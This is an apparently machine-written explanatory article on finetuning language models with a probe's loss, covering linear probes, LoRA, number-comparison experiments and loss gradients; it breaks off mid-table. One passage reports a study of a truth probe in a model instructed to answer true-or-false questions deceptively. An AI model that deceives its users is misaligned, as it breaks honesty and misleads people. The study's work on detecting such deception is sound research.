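# Finetuning language models with a probe's loss to improve what they say

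## Hidden states, probes and written answers

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As it processes a prompt, it computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact from these hidden states, such as whether a statement is true or which of two numbers is larger. Probes can often recover the right answer from the hidden states even when the model then writes the wrong one.

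Probe-loss finetuning is meant to close the gap between what a probe can read from a model's hidden states and what the model writes. Ordinary finetuning trains a model further on example texts and corrects it only for the text it produces. Probe-loss finetuning adds the probe's prediction error to the training objective, so training also changes the hidden states to make the fact easier for the probe to read. This may or may not improve the written answers. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) report the most direct test in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. They asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. After finetuning, the written answers were on average about three percentage points more accurate with the probe's loss than without it.

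### From prompt to next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts by looking up a vector for each token of the prompt, and a stack of layers (32 of them in Mistral-7B, one of the seven models) then revises those vectors in turn. Each layer makes two additions to a token's state h. In the notation of a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified:

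h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of that token and every earlier one. Close matches get large weights, and the layer adds the weighted sum of those tokens' value vectors to the state. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small nonlinear network that works on each token separately. The formulas leave out a rescaling step, but they show that a hidden state is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it.

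In the prompt "Q: Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580? A:", the hidden states at the first number contain no information about the second, because a token's hidden states depend only on that token and those before it. The final colon comes after both numbers, so its hidden states can encode a comparison of them. The model also starts its answer from the colon. It multiplies the colon's last-layer hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every possible next token a score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs again. Yuchi and colleagues always took the most probable token. They fitted their comparison probes at the last token of the prompt, so the probe and the written answer both start from that token's hidden states, though the probe may read a lower layer.

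### Linear probes

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property is logistic regression on a hidden state:

P(y = 1) = σ(w·h + b)

Here y = 1 might mean that the first number is larger. The vector w has one weight for each entry of h, b is a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe predicts "first number larger" whenever w·h + b is positive, so a flat boundary through the space of hidden states separates its two predictions.

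Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to make its log-loss small. If the probe gives probability p to y = 1, its loss on that example is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

When y = 1, the loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.30 for a probability of 0.1, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. This quantity is called the probe loss when it is also used to train the model. Yuchi and colleagues also fitted probes for quantities, which predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number. These probes omit the σ and minimise squared error instead.

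A successful probe is weaker evidence than it seems, because the answer to the comparison can already be worked out from the prompt, and later layers cannot add information about the prompt. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrated this with a photograph of a lion and the same file as raw hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the photograph lets a person quickly recognize the lion. They also fitted probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The probes' error rate fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block, because the layers had put the information into a form that a linear classifier could use.

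A property is "decodable" here if a fresh probe, fitted after training and with no part in it, can read the property from the hidden states. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one might compute the property itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a check for this by Hewitt and Liang, who gave probes randomised labels that the probes could learn only by memorising. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones. The difference tended to be smaller for nonlinear probes, so their accuracy was weaker evidence about the model.

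### Finetuning and LoRA

Finetuning takes a pretrained model and continues its training on examples of a task. Each example pairs a prompt with a target text, and the language-modelling loss is

−Σ log P(target token | prompt and earlier target tokens)

summed over the target's tokens. It is small when the model gives high probability to each correct next token. Backpropagation works out the gradient, that is, how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and an optimiser moves the weights accordingly.

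Full finetuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory and computation for models with billions of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, needs less of both. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is a small number called the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model.

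Yuchi and colleagues applied rank-16 LoRA only to the matrices that produce queries and values, leaving the MLP weights unchanged. Both of their losses could therefore alter the model only through how much weight attention gives to earlier tokens and what content it copies from them.

### Three uses of a probe

Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers. They blocked the probes' gradients from flowing back into the network, so the probes could take a reading at each layer without influencing the model. Most probing research since then has worked the same way, on a frozen model.

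Probe-loss finetuning removes the diode. The objective becomes

total loss = language-modelling loss + β × probe loss

where β, the probe weight, sets how much the probe's errors count. The gradient of the probe loss now runs through w into the hidden state, and from there into the trainable weights of the layers that produced it. Alain and Bengio had glimpsed a version of this in reverse. They wondered what would happen if one trained a network so that some of its layers became *less* useful to linear classifiers, and remarked that such probes would no longer be non-invasive. A probe that takes part in training also stops being a neutral instrument, since it and the model have adapted to each other. Measuring what the trained model's states contain takes a fresh probe.

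A probe can also stay fixed and supply scores that training uses as labels for texts or as rewards. The scores change which outputs training favours, but no gradient passes through the probe into the hidden states.

Researchers were attaching losses to hidden layers before they began probing language models. In *Deeply-Supervised Nets* (2014), Lee, Xie and colleagues gave every hidden layer of an image classifier its own small classifier and added the resulting "companion" losses to the output loss. They wanted to make early layers more informative and to counter vanishing gradients, the weakening of the training signal as it travels back through a deep network. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error rate of one design fell from 0.50 to 0.39 percent. This technique is called deep supervision. *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* (2022) limits the term to extra losses at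 hidden layers, which excludes networks with several losses only at the final layer. Lee and colleagues trained every layer on the same label as the output. *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (2018) instead trained hidden layers on simpler concepts that lead up to the final one. The number-comparison experiment is closer to the original design, because the probe's label (which number is larger) determines the written answer.

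### Decodable and used

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Belinkov traces this problem to the method. The researcher trains the model first and the probe afterwards, and the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on what the model does with the hidden state. Hidden states also hold much more information than any single answer could need. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to models that handle both pictures and text, and asked for a one-word answer on whether some object was present. Probes on the hidden states recovered the colours and number of background objects with near-perfect accuracy, although the question had mentioned none of them.

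A common way to test whether a model uses a property is to erase the probe's direction w from the hidden state h, replacing h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, and let the remaining layers run. If the behaviour changes, the model was relying on something along that direction. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a test of this kind on two-layer transformers trained on nested brackets. A probe could decode the nesting depth, and on the harder versions of the task its estimates had a correlation of about 0.67 with the true depth. Erasing the depth information did not reduce the models' accuracy, but blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points.

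Sharma and colleagues don't take this as proof that the model ignores depth, and neither do I, because further interventions on the query and key vectors indicated that depth helps determine where attention goes. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that a model may hold a second copy of the erased information elsewhere.

The features a probe reads can also overlap only partly with those that influence the answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B when the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the hidden state into thousands of features and ranked these twice, by alignment with the probe and by influence on the model's answer. Only twelve features were in the top hundred of both lists. Removing shared features flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how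 many they removed, against 6 percent for features that ranked high only for the probe. Across five repetitions with resampled data the difference was smaller, 10.5 against 5.9 percent, so the features that ranked high only for the probe also had some effect.

When a probe is right and the model's written answer is wrong, the information may still have reached the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example. Suppose the right answer is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the last hidden state equals it. Let the logit for "0" always be 0, and let the logit for "1" be the right answer minus 2, so either −2 or −1. The model then always writes "0" and is wrong half the time, while a probe on the hidden state is right on every one of those errors. But the answer can also be read from the logit for "1", which is −1 only when the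 right answer is 1. Adding 1.5 to that logit would correct every error without changing the hidden state.

They tried to tell the two situations apart in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, by asking it which word a prompt had paired with a given name. On 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, a decoder fitted to the final hidden state had no detectable advantage over one fitted to the logits. The test was weak because both decoders found the right word less than a fifth of the time.

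If the layers above the probe ignore the direction w, training could drive the probe loss to zero without changing the written answer. If the fault is an offset like the one in the counterexample, finetuning on text alone could fix it, and the probe loss would add nothing. The probe loss can help when the later layers use the property, or learn to during finetuning, and benefit from a clearer version of it in the hidden state. An accuracy gain alone does not show that this happened. Yuchi and colleagues list "Probing reveals representation, not usage" among their limitations, and they never altered the hidden states of a finished model to see how its text changed.

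### Two senses of verbalized reasoning

A verbalized answer is the answer a model writes, as opposed to what a probe reads. "Verbalized reasoning" is more ambiguous, but it can mean a short written answer to a question that takes some inference. To write "580" in the example above, a model has to relate two notations and compare two magnitudes, and it does both in its hidden states before writing the first token.

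The phrase can also mean a chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps, such as "5.7 × 10² is 570", before it answers. Each step becomes part of the model's input, so later steps can build on it. A reader can also check the steps separately from the answer, because a chain can contain a false step and still end in the right answer.

Yuchi and colleagues tested only short answers. Their prompts end in "A:", and the worked example in each prompt gives only a number as its answer. Two of their seven models are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which normally writes out long chains of thought, but they scored these two on the same short format as the rest. They therefore did not test whether a probe loss makes written reasoning steps more accurate.

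## Measuring the gap between what a probe reads and what the model says

The argument for a probe loss starts from questions that a probe gets right but the model gets wrong in writing. Yuchi and colleagues counted these before finetuning. They generated 11,200 pairs of numbers, 1,400 for each length from two to nine digits, and converted one number in each pair to scientific notation. They used 8,000 pairs for training, 1,600 for validation and 1,600 for testing. In one version, both numbers start as whole numbers, and in another they can have decimals, as in 570.23 against 8.716 × 10². All the exponents are positive.

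To get written answers, they gave each model a prompt with one worked example, in which the question was which is larger, 9.9 × 10² or 100, and the answer was 9.9 × 10². The prompt ended with the same question about a test pair. They also trained a comparison probe at each layer. Accuracy on the test pairs, in percent, was as follows.

| Model | Written answer | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
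| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.81 | 95.62 | 37.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.19 | 97.38 | 33.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.81 | 98.44 | 47.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.06 | 94.81 | 39.75 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 50.00 | 96.44 | 46.44 |
| OLMo-2-1124-7B | 53.44 | 93.50 | 40.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00 | 98.88 | 28.88 |
| Average | 57.33 | 96.44 | 39.11 |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so most of the models' written answers were barely better than chance. The two columns come from slightly different prompts, because Yuchi and colleagues left out the worked example when they collected hidden states for the probes, to see what the model encodes without help. The probe therefore did not read the same hidden state that produced the written answer, and its accuracy on the prompt with the example is unknown.

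### Magnitudes and close pairs

A model could answer the question by estimating both numbers and comparing the estimates. Yuchi and colleagues used their regression probes for quantities, which read the last token of each number, to test how well the hidden states support such estimates. If m is the median absolute error of the predicted base-2 logarithms, the median relative error is 2ᵐ − 1. For Mistral-7B, the median relative error was about 2.3 percent on the synthetic prompts and 19.06 percent on numbers from scientific papers.

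The smaller error depends on the narrow data. Yuchi and colleagues attribute it to overfitting to one prompt format, and the probes transferred poorly even between notations. A probe trained on decimals explained 56 percent of the variance for numbers in scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation explained 34 percent for decimals. A probe trained on both explained more than 99.8 percent. So a single linear map can work for both notations, but the researchers needed labelled examples of both to find it.

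Comparing the regression probes' estimates became less accurate when the two numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and was no better than chance when they differed by less than about 15 percent. The opening example falls in that range, since 580 is less than 2 percent larger than 5.7 × 10². The classifier probes, which directly predict which number is larger, also did worse on close pairs but generally stayed more accurate, and in four of the seven models much more accurate. Yuchi and colleagues take this as a sign that those four models carry out the comparison internally and don't just store two magnitudes. The models' written answers became less accurate as the numbers got longer, but the probes did not.

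They also looked for a link between the two columns of the table. Across the seven models, written accuracy rose with the average accuracy of probes on the first three layers, even though those early probes were still poor. They suggest that later layers can use information only if it is available early. That is plausible, but seven models is a small sample, and the accuracy of the best probes does not follow the same pattern. Llama-2's probe is second only to Qwen3's, yet its written answers are close to chance.

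### One example against 8,000

The accuracies alone don't establish that the models have the answer and fail to express it, which is what the title *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* suggests. The comparison was uneven, because the probe learned from 8,000 labelled pairs which direction in the hidden state separates the two answers, while the model had to work out the task from one example.

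Two of the models seem to have learned the wrong thing from it. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always answered with the second number, whatever the numbers were, which gives about 50 percent on a balanced test set. Yuchi and colleagues then swapped the two numbers in the worked example. Llama-2 switched completely, and in both versions it always chose the position that had held the example's answer. Mistral and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B did the same to a lesser extent, and OLMo-2 slightly preferred the second number either way. (The paper is inconsistent about which version came first. Its appendix puts the original example's answer in second place, but the printed prompt has it in first place.)

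A habit like this could hide a comparison that does reach the logits, as the constant offset does in Ravulapalli and Chadha's example. Removing the habit would then be simpler than improving how the model encodes the comparison. Yuchi and colleagues did not report the probabilities the models gave to the two numbers, which would have shown whether this was happening.

Every model's accuracy rose as the prompt included more examples, levelling off at around five. Alternating the position of the right answer across the examples removed the positional bias of Llama-2, Mistral and OLMo-2, but not that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Part of the gap in the table therefore comes from using a one-example prompt. Yuchi and colleagues argue that basic numeracy should need as few examples as possible. This is a reasonable standard for judging a model, but someone deciding how to train one needs to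 know how much of the gap remains with a better prompt.

Some of the gap remained. With five examples, the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models still had around chance accuracy when the numbers differed by less than about 7 percent. None of the examples contained a pair that close, so better-chosen examples might have helped here too.

Yuchi and colleagues report in a footnote that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100 percent accuracy. This is also evidence against the idea that the errors on mixed notations came only from misunderstanding the question. If the prompts were similar, the models could follow the question and write the larger number, and only the mixture of notations caused errors. The footnote doesn't give the prompts or list the models.

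The fairest comparison trains the probes and the model on the same labels. Ordinary finetuning on the 8,000 training pairs raised the average written accuracy to 91.6 percent, which reduced the gap with the original probes from 39 points to about 5. Finetuning also changes the model, so this doesn't prove that the other 34 points came only from missing examples, but it does show that they don't justify adding a probe loss, since ordinary finetuning removes them.

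### Control tasks and confounds

Probe accuracy needs a baseline as well, such as the accuracy that the same probe reaches by memorising random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built such a baseline for part-of-speech tagging. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. They defined selectivity as

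selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The probes read hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones, and the difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one nonlinear hidden layer scored about the same on the real tags (97.3 percent) but reached 92.8 percent on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Training on fewer sentences made the tagging probes more selective, since memorising takes more examples than learning a general rule.

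Low selectivity could mean only that the hidden states make individual words easy to recognise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows that a probe's accuracy on random tags drops substantially when the trained model is replaced with one that has random weights, and concludes that control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

Yuchi and colleagues report no control task, and copying Hewitt and Liang's would not have worked. Number pairs rarely repeat, so a probe can't use memorised random labels on new pairs, and its control accuracy would be about 50 percent whatever its capacity. A useful control has to attach the random labels to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position in the chain of thought to build controls for probes that predict whether patching in a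 hidden state from that chain will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by reading the position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the true labels among the states at each position, which preserves the position's success rate but assigns the labels to states at random. A probe that beats the second control can tell apart states at the same position.

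For number pairs, the first digits are an obvious thing to control for. If both numbers in a pair have the same length, as in the paper's examples of its data, the exponent never determines which is larger. If every first digit is also equally likely, a rule that compares only the first digits and guesses when they match would be right about 94.4 percent of the time, because the digits match in one-ninth of pairs and half of those guesses are wrong. The three least accurate probes in the table scored 93.5, 94.8 and 95.6 percent. These probes may have read little more than the two first digits, which is far from reading the numbers' magnitudes. This explanation fits less well for the other four probes, which scored higher, and for the four models whose probes did much better than the magnitude estimates on close pairs. Testing the probes only on pairs with the same first digit would clearly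 show whether they read more than that digit.

The way researchers assemble a dataset can also introduce a confound. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, took 750 questions from three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A linear probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy, but because each type came from a single benchmark, the probe could have been detecting the benchmark's style instead. The researchers then used regression to remove from the hidden states whatever the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response could predict. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, where chance is 33.3 percent.

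They conclude that the separation came entirely from format, but the test can't show this. The benchmark and the type of reasoning are the same label in this dataset, so removing one also removes the other, and a probe that detected genuine reasoning differences would have fallen to chance too. The experiment does show that the 100 percent figure is uninformative. Separating the two explanations would require several types of reasoning within one benchmark format.

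It also helps to compare a probe with a classifier that sees only the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a long chain of thought would end in a correct answer. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe reached 0.81 for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and the frequency of backtracking, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Both gaps were smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had decided in advance to require before crediting the probe with using information from the hidden states.

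### Gaps outside arithmetic

The same kind of gap appears in other tasks. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) labelled requests to an AI assistant on three yes-or-no questions: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. They trained one linear probe per question on 1,600 requests and tested the probes on 920 others. They also asked the models to write the labels themselves, giving them the definitions and four worked examples.

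For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three labels right on 94.02 percent of requests, while the model wrote all three correctly on 68.04 percent. Most of the difference came from the question about the need for outside information, on which the probe scored 97.28 percent and the model 78.80 percent. On the question about changing the world, they were almost equal, at 99.24 and 98.04 percent. Across four models, the gap in getting all three labels right ranged from 25 to 38 percentage points.

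Choo and colleagues also counted how often each method succeeded where the other failed, which is more useful for planning a training run than the averages. On 29.6 percent of requests, only the probes got all three labels right, and on 3.6 percent only the written answer did. The probes could therefore have helped with most of the model's errors.

One text-only baseline, a classifier trained on words and short character sequences from the same 1,600 requests with no access to the language model, got all three labels right on 85.98 percent of the test set, 18 points above Llama's written labels and 8 below its probes. Much of the gap between the probes and the written labels could therefore come from learning the researchers' labelling scheme from 1,600 examples. The hidden states did contribute something, since Llama's probes scored 60.45 percent on 220 requests with misleading wording,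 while the text baselines scored 36 to 39. One of these requests mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live data, but gives the number it asks for. Choo and colleagues warn that the probes and the prompts had different kinds of access to the model, and that the gap doesn't show the models could never write the right labels.

A second study, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), found near-perfect probes that would be of little use for improving answers. It gave models with 3 to 8 billion parameters multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier step's answer with a wrong one. Linear probes distinguished these corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model configurations. The AUROC barely changed when no problem appeared in both the training and test data, and it stayed above 0.91 for types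 of error absent from the probe's training data.

The models' text gave almost no sign of the corruption. Four of the five configurations never hedged in 258 responses each, and the fifth, which wrote long chains of thought, hedged in 1 to 2 percent. But the prompts asked for the next answer, not whether the earlier ones were right. A wrong answer to a direct question about the earlier answers would be stronger evidence that the models couldn't report the corruption than their failure to mention it here.

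The same probes could not predict which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53, which is chance). When Goel and colleagues had the model redo the corrupted step, the share of problems the probe flagged fell from 96–100 percent to 32–39 percent, but accuracy didn't rise to match. A probe loss for "this context contains an error" would therefore strengthen a signal that probes can already read almost perfectly and that has no visible link to whether the model recovers. In the number task, by contrast, the probe's label determines the correct answer.

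### The number task in newer models

Yuchi and colleagues also tested two larger models without access to their hidden states. GPT-4.1 scored 94.19 percent and GPT-4.1-mini 92.12 percent with one example, and both did worst on close pairs. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Newer results cover related tasks but not this exact question under the same conditions.

Some apparent failures come from the scoring. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave five setups of newer open models, including Qwen3.5 and Mistral Small 4, addition problems with quantities in scientific notation. A strict answer-checking program marked between 0.5 and 34.7 percent of the answers correct because it did not recognise the form 1.494 × 10⁴. After Atta-Duncan converted such answers to a form the program could read, between 88.6 and 99.6 percent were correct, and many of the remaining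 failures were responses that hit the length limit. Yuchi and colleagues don't describe how they matched written answers to the two numbers. Matching errors could hardly explain why Llama-2 kept choosing one position, but they could have affected the smaller differences between models.

Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on 44 combinations of basic number tasks and notations. With Gemini set to minimal reasoning, the models scored 76.6, 82.2 and 92.5 percent on numbers of ordinary length, and 40.2, 50.0 and 63.4 percent on longer numbers. With extended reasoning, Gemini's score rose to 85.0 percent on longer numbers but fell to 86.4 percent on ordinary lengths, and it used about 21 times as many tokens per question. Ni gives no separate result for comparisons across notations. All three companies have since released newer models.

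Written reasoning made an even bigger difference in *Large Decision Models* (2026), which compares it with decisions read from a single pass through the model. On three computation tasks (date arithmetic, numeric comparison and legal deadlines), the single-pass decisions were right 56 to 66 percent of the time at every model size tested. With step-by-step reasoning, the same models scored 98 to 100 percent. The single-pass errors were off by only a day or a few dollars. Current models still seem to struggle with exact numerical questions when they have to answer at once, and written reasoning largely fixes this. A probe loss is of most interest where that reasoning would be too slow or too expensive.

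### When a gap justifies a probe loss

The cheap checks come first, because any of the first three can make the rest unnecessary.

1. **Score by value and look at the errors.** Accept every correct way of writing an answer. Swap the order of the options, both in the question and in the examples, to find positional habits.
2. **Improve the prompt.** Try at least five varied examples that include hard cases. If the application allows it, let the model reason in writing before it answers.
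3. **Finetune on the text alone.** Use the same labelled examples that the probe gets, and measure the gap again on held-out questions. Only the errors that remain are a reason to try a probe loss.
4. **Refit the probe on the finetuned model.** Take the hidden states from the exact prompts that produce the written answers, and keep near-duplicate questions out of the test set.
5. **Compare the probe with simpler explanations.** Use control labels tied to surface features that recur in the data. Add the strongest classifier that can be built from those features, which *Excess Separability* (2026) also requires when a probe is meant to tell two sets of questions apart.
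6. **Count the questions that only the probe gets right.** A probe can have a higher average than the model and still fail on the model's remaining errors. If it does, the hidden states may need better information, and the gap is no evidence that the model already has it.
7. **Check that the property matters for the answer.** The probe's label should determine the written answer or be a step towards it. If the probe's output has no relation to which answers are wrong, a clearer signal is unlikely to correct them.

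## Building the training objective

Ordinary finetuning on the 8,000 number pairs still left about 8 percent of the written answers wrong, and a probe loss is worth adding only if it reduces those errors. The researcher chooses what the probe predicts, which hidden state it takes as input and how much weight its loss gets. A training step is then much like an ordinary one. The model processes a prompt and its answer once, the training code computes a text loss from the output and a probe loss from one hidden state, and the optimiser reduces their weighted sum.

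### Label, token and layer

In the number task, the label is 1 if the first number is larger and 0 otherwise. A program can compute the label from the numbers, so nobody has to label examples by hand, and the labels stay correct however the model changes during training.

Labels about the model's own behaviour can go out of date during finetuning, because the changed model may answer differently. *HARISSA* (2026) describes self-checks for language models that run locally. One part of the training attaches a small classifier, called a head, and uses stored answers from the original model to teach it to predict whether an answer was right. The developers therefore discard the heads after training and fit new probes on the finetuned model's own answers.

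The probe must read a token late enough for the relevant information to be available, so the comparison probe reads the prompt's final colon. In *HARISSA*, the head that evaluates an answer reads the last generated token, and the heads for the system's possible actions read the last token of the prompt, before any answer has been generated.

The probe loss can also reward the model for comparing the two numbers at the colon when the text loss does not. Llama-2 splits numbers into single digits, so the answers "5.7 × 10²" and "580" begin with the same token, and the model can predict that token perfectly without knowing which number is larger. The text loss rewards the comparison only at a later token, where the two answers differ. This happens whenever the two numbers share a first digit, which includes most of the close pairs that the models find hardest.

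Yuchi and colleagues tried probes at ten depths and got the best written answers with one at 90 percent, which is about layer 29 of 32 in Mistral-7B. They had earlier found that written accuracy across models correlated with the quality of probes on the first three layers. A late probe can still improve early hidden states, because training on its loss also changes the layers below it.

The probe is linear, so it has little capacity to lower its loss by doing the comparison itself. For real scientific text, where a single linear probe predicted magnitudes less accurately, Yuchi and colleagues suggest using a two-layer network, or using several linear probes and counting only the smallest of their losses. They add that neither may be necessary, because finetuning could reorganise the hidden states until one linear probe is enough.

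### The three losses

Yuchi and colleagues started with this objective:

L = L_LM + αL_reg + βL_cls

L_LM is the language-modelling loss, which trains the model to write the right number. L_reg is the squared error of the regression probe for magnitudes. For a number x whose last token has hidden state h, it is

(v·h + c − log₂ x)²

where v and c are the regression probe's weights. L_cls is the log-loss of the comparison probe at the colon. The weight α does for the magnitude loss what β does for the comparison loss.

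Yuchi and colleagues don't say whether L_LM covers the answer alone or the whole text including the question. The numbers in the questions are random, and a uniformly random digit has an average log-loss of at least ln 10, or about 2.30. Training can't lower that minimum, so including the question would add a large loss that has nothing to do with comparing numbers. It would also change the effect of a given β, as would averaging the loss over tokens instead of summing it. For a four-token answer, the average is a quarter of the sum, so the same β gives the probe four times as much relative weight. Anyone who copies β = 0.02 into another training setup should check these conventions first. Computing L_LM on the answer alone is the simpler choice for this task.

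Another common way to write the objective uses weights that add up to one. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains a linear head to flag made-up names and other entities as a model writes, together with optional LoRA weights in the layers before the head. Its loss is

(1 − λ)L_probe + λL_reg

Here L_reg is a regularisation term (not the magnitude loss above) that limits how much the model changes. It is either the language-modelling loss or a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. If it is the language-modelling loss, dividing the whole objective by λ gives the one used here without the magnitude term, with β = (1 − λ)/λ. A β of 0.02 corresponds to a λ of about 0.98. The hallucination detector work aims to produce a good probe, and includes the language-modelling loss to protect the model. Probe-loss finetuning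 instead uses the probe to improve the model's text.

### The gradient at the hidden state

Write z = w·h + b for the comparison probe's logit, so that σ(z) is the probability in its log-loss. The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Differentiating the two parts of the loss with respect to z gives −y(1 − σ(z)) and (1 − y)σ(z), which add up to σ(z) − y. Changing h changes z in proportion to w, so the gradient of the weighted probe loss at the hidden state is

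β(σ(w·h + b) − y)w

The bracket is the probe's error, its predicted probability minus the label. Training moves against the gradient, so the update pushes h along −w when the predicted probability of "first number larger" is too high, and along +w when it is too low. The push is at most β‖w‖ long, however wrong the probe is.

Suppose the model is asked whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The first number is 570, so the label is 0. If the probe's logit is 0.4, it gives "first number larger" a probability of σ(0.4) ≈ 0.599, which is a mild mistake. The probe's loss is −log(1 − 0.599) ≈ 0.91, and with β = 0.02 this adds about 0.018 to the total loss. The gradient of this added term with respect to h is 0.02 × 0.599w, or about 0.012w. If the probe stayed the same, training would have to move h by 0.8/‖w‖ along −w to change the logit from 0.4 to −0.4.

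If the probe had been confidently right, with a logit of −4, the gradient would have been about 0.0004w, roughly 33 times smaller. The probe loss therefore acts mostly on pairs that the probe gets wrong or nearly wrong.

Even with a small β, the probe term could matter more towards the end of training. When the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, the text loss is 0.69, so a probe term of 0.018 makes up less than 3 percent of the total and may be negligible. When that probability reaches 0.98, the text loss is only 0.020, and the probe term is about as large if the probe is still unsure about that pair. The gradients could have different proportions from the losses because they also depend on the length of w.

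### Which weights the probe loss changes

The gradient enters the model at the colon's hidden state in the probed layer and flows backwards through everything that contributed to that state. Attention copied information from earlier tokens to the colon at each layer, so the gradient also reaches those tokens' hidden states in lower layers, including those of the digits of both numbers. It passes through the frozen MLPs and key matrices but changes only the LoRA corrections to the query and value matrices, at every layer up to the probed one.

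The probe loss gives no gradient to the layers above the probed one, because the probed state doesn't depend on them. With a probe at layer 29 of Mistral-7B, only the text loss trains the LoRA weights in layers 30 to 32, so those layers have to learn from it how to use whatever the probe loss has made clearer. For the same reason, the hallucination detector has LoRA weights only in the layers before its head.

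The probe loss also sends no gradient to the hidden states of the answer's tokens, which come after the colon. It can still affect them, because a layer applies the same LoRA matrices to every token. A correction that helps move information about the two numbers into the colon's hidden state also changes how the model processes the digits it has already written.

### Starting weights, β and learning rate

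The gradient formula has w as a factor, so the probe's starting weights matter. If w starts at zero, the hidden state gets no gradient in the first step. If w starts at random, the model begins by adjusting its hidden states along a direction unrelated to the comparison. Yuchi and colleagues avoided both problems by first fitting the probe on the same 8,000 training pairs, with the model frozen and a penalty on large weights. They then trained the probe and the LoRA weights together for three epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 16, for a total of 1,500 steps.

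Using the same pairs for both stages may weaken the gradient during joint training. Mistral's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so a linear probe has enough weights that it can fit 8,000 examples closely. It probably makes fewer mistakes on these pairs than on new ones, and the gradient is small where the probe is already right. Fitting the probe on a separate set of pairs would give it a more realistic error rate at the start of joint training.

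The optimiser was AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. The LoRA weights receive gradients from both losses, and β sets the balance between them. The probe's weights receive gradients only from the probe loss, so how fast they move depends on the learning rate and barely changes whether that loss is multiplied by 0.02 or by 2. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, each probe weight can move by at most about 0.075 in 1,500 steps, and by about 0.005 in the first hundred. A probe that started at zero would therefore have little influence on the model for much of the run, which is another reason to fit it beforehand.

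Yuchi and colleagues fixed the LoRA rank at 16, the scaling parameter at 32 and the dropout rate at 0.1. They searched over four other settings and chose the combination with the highest written accuracy on the 1,600 validation pairs.

| Setting | Values in the search | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|
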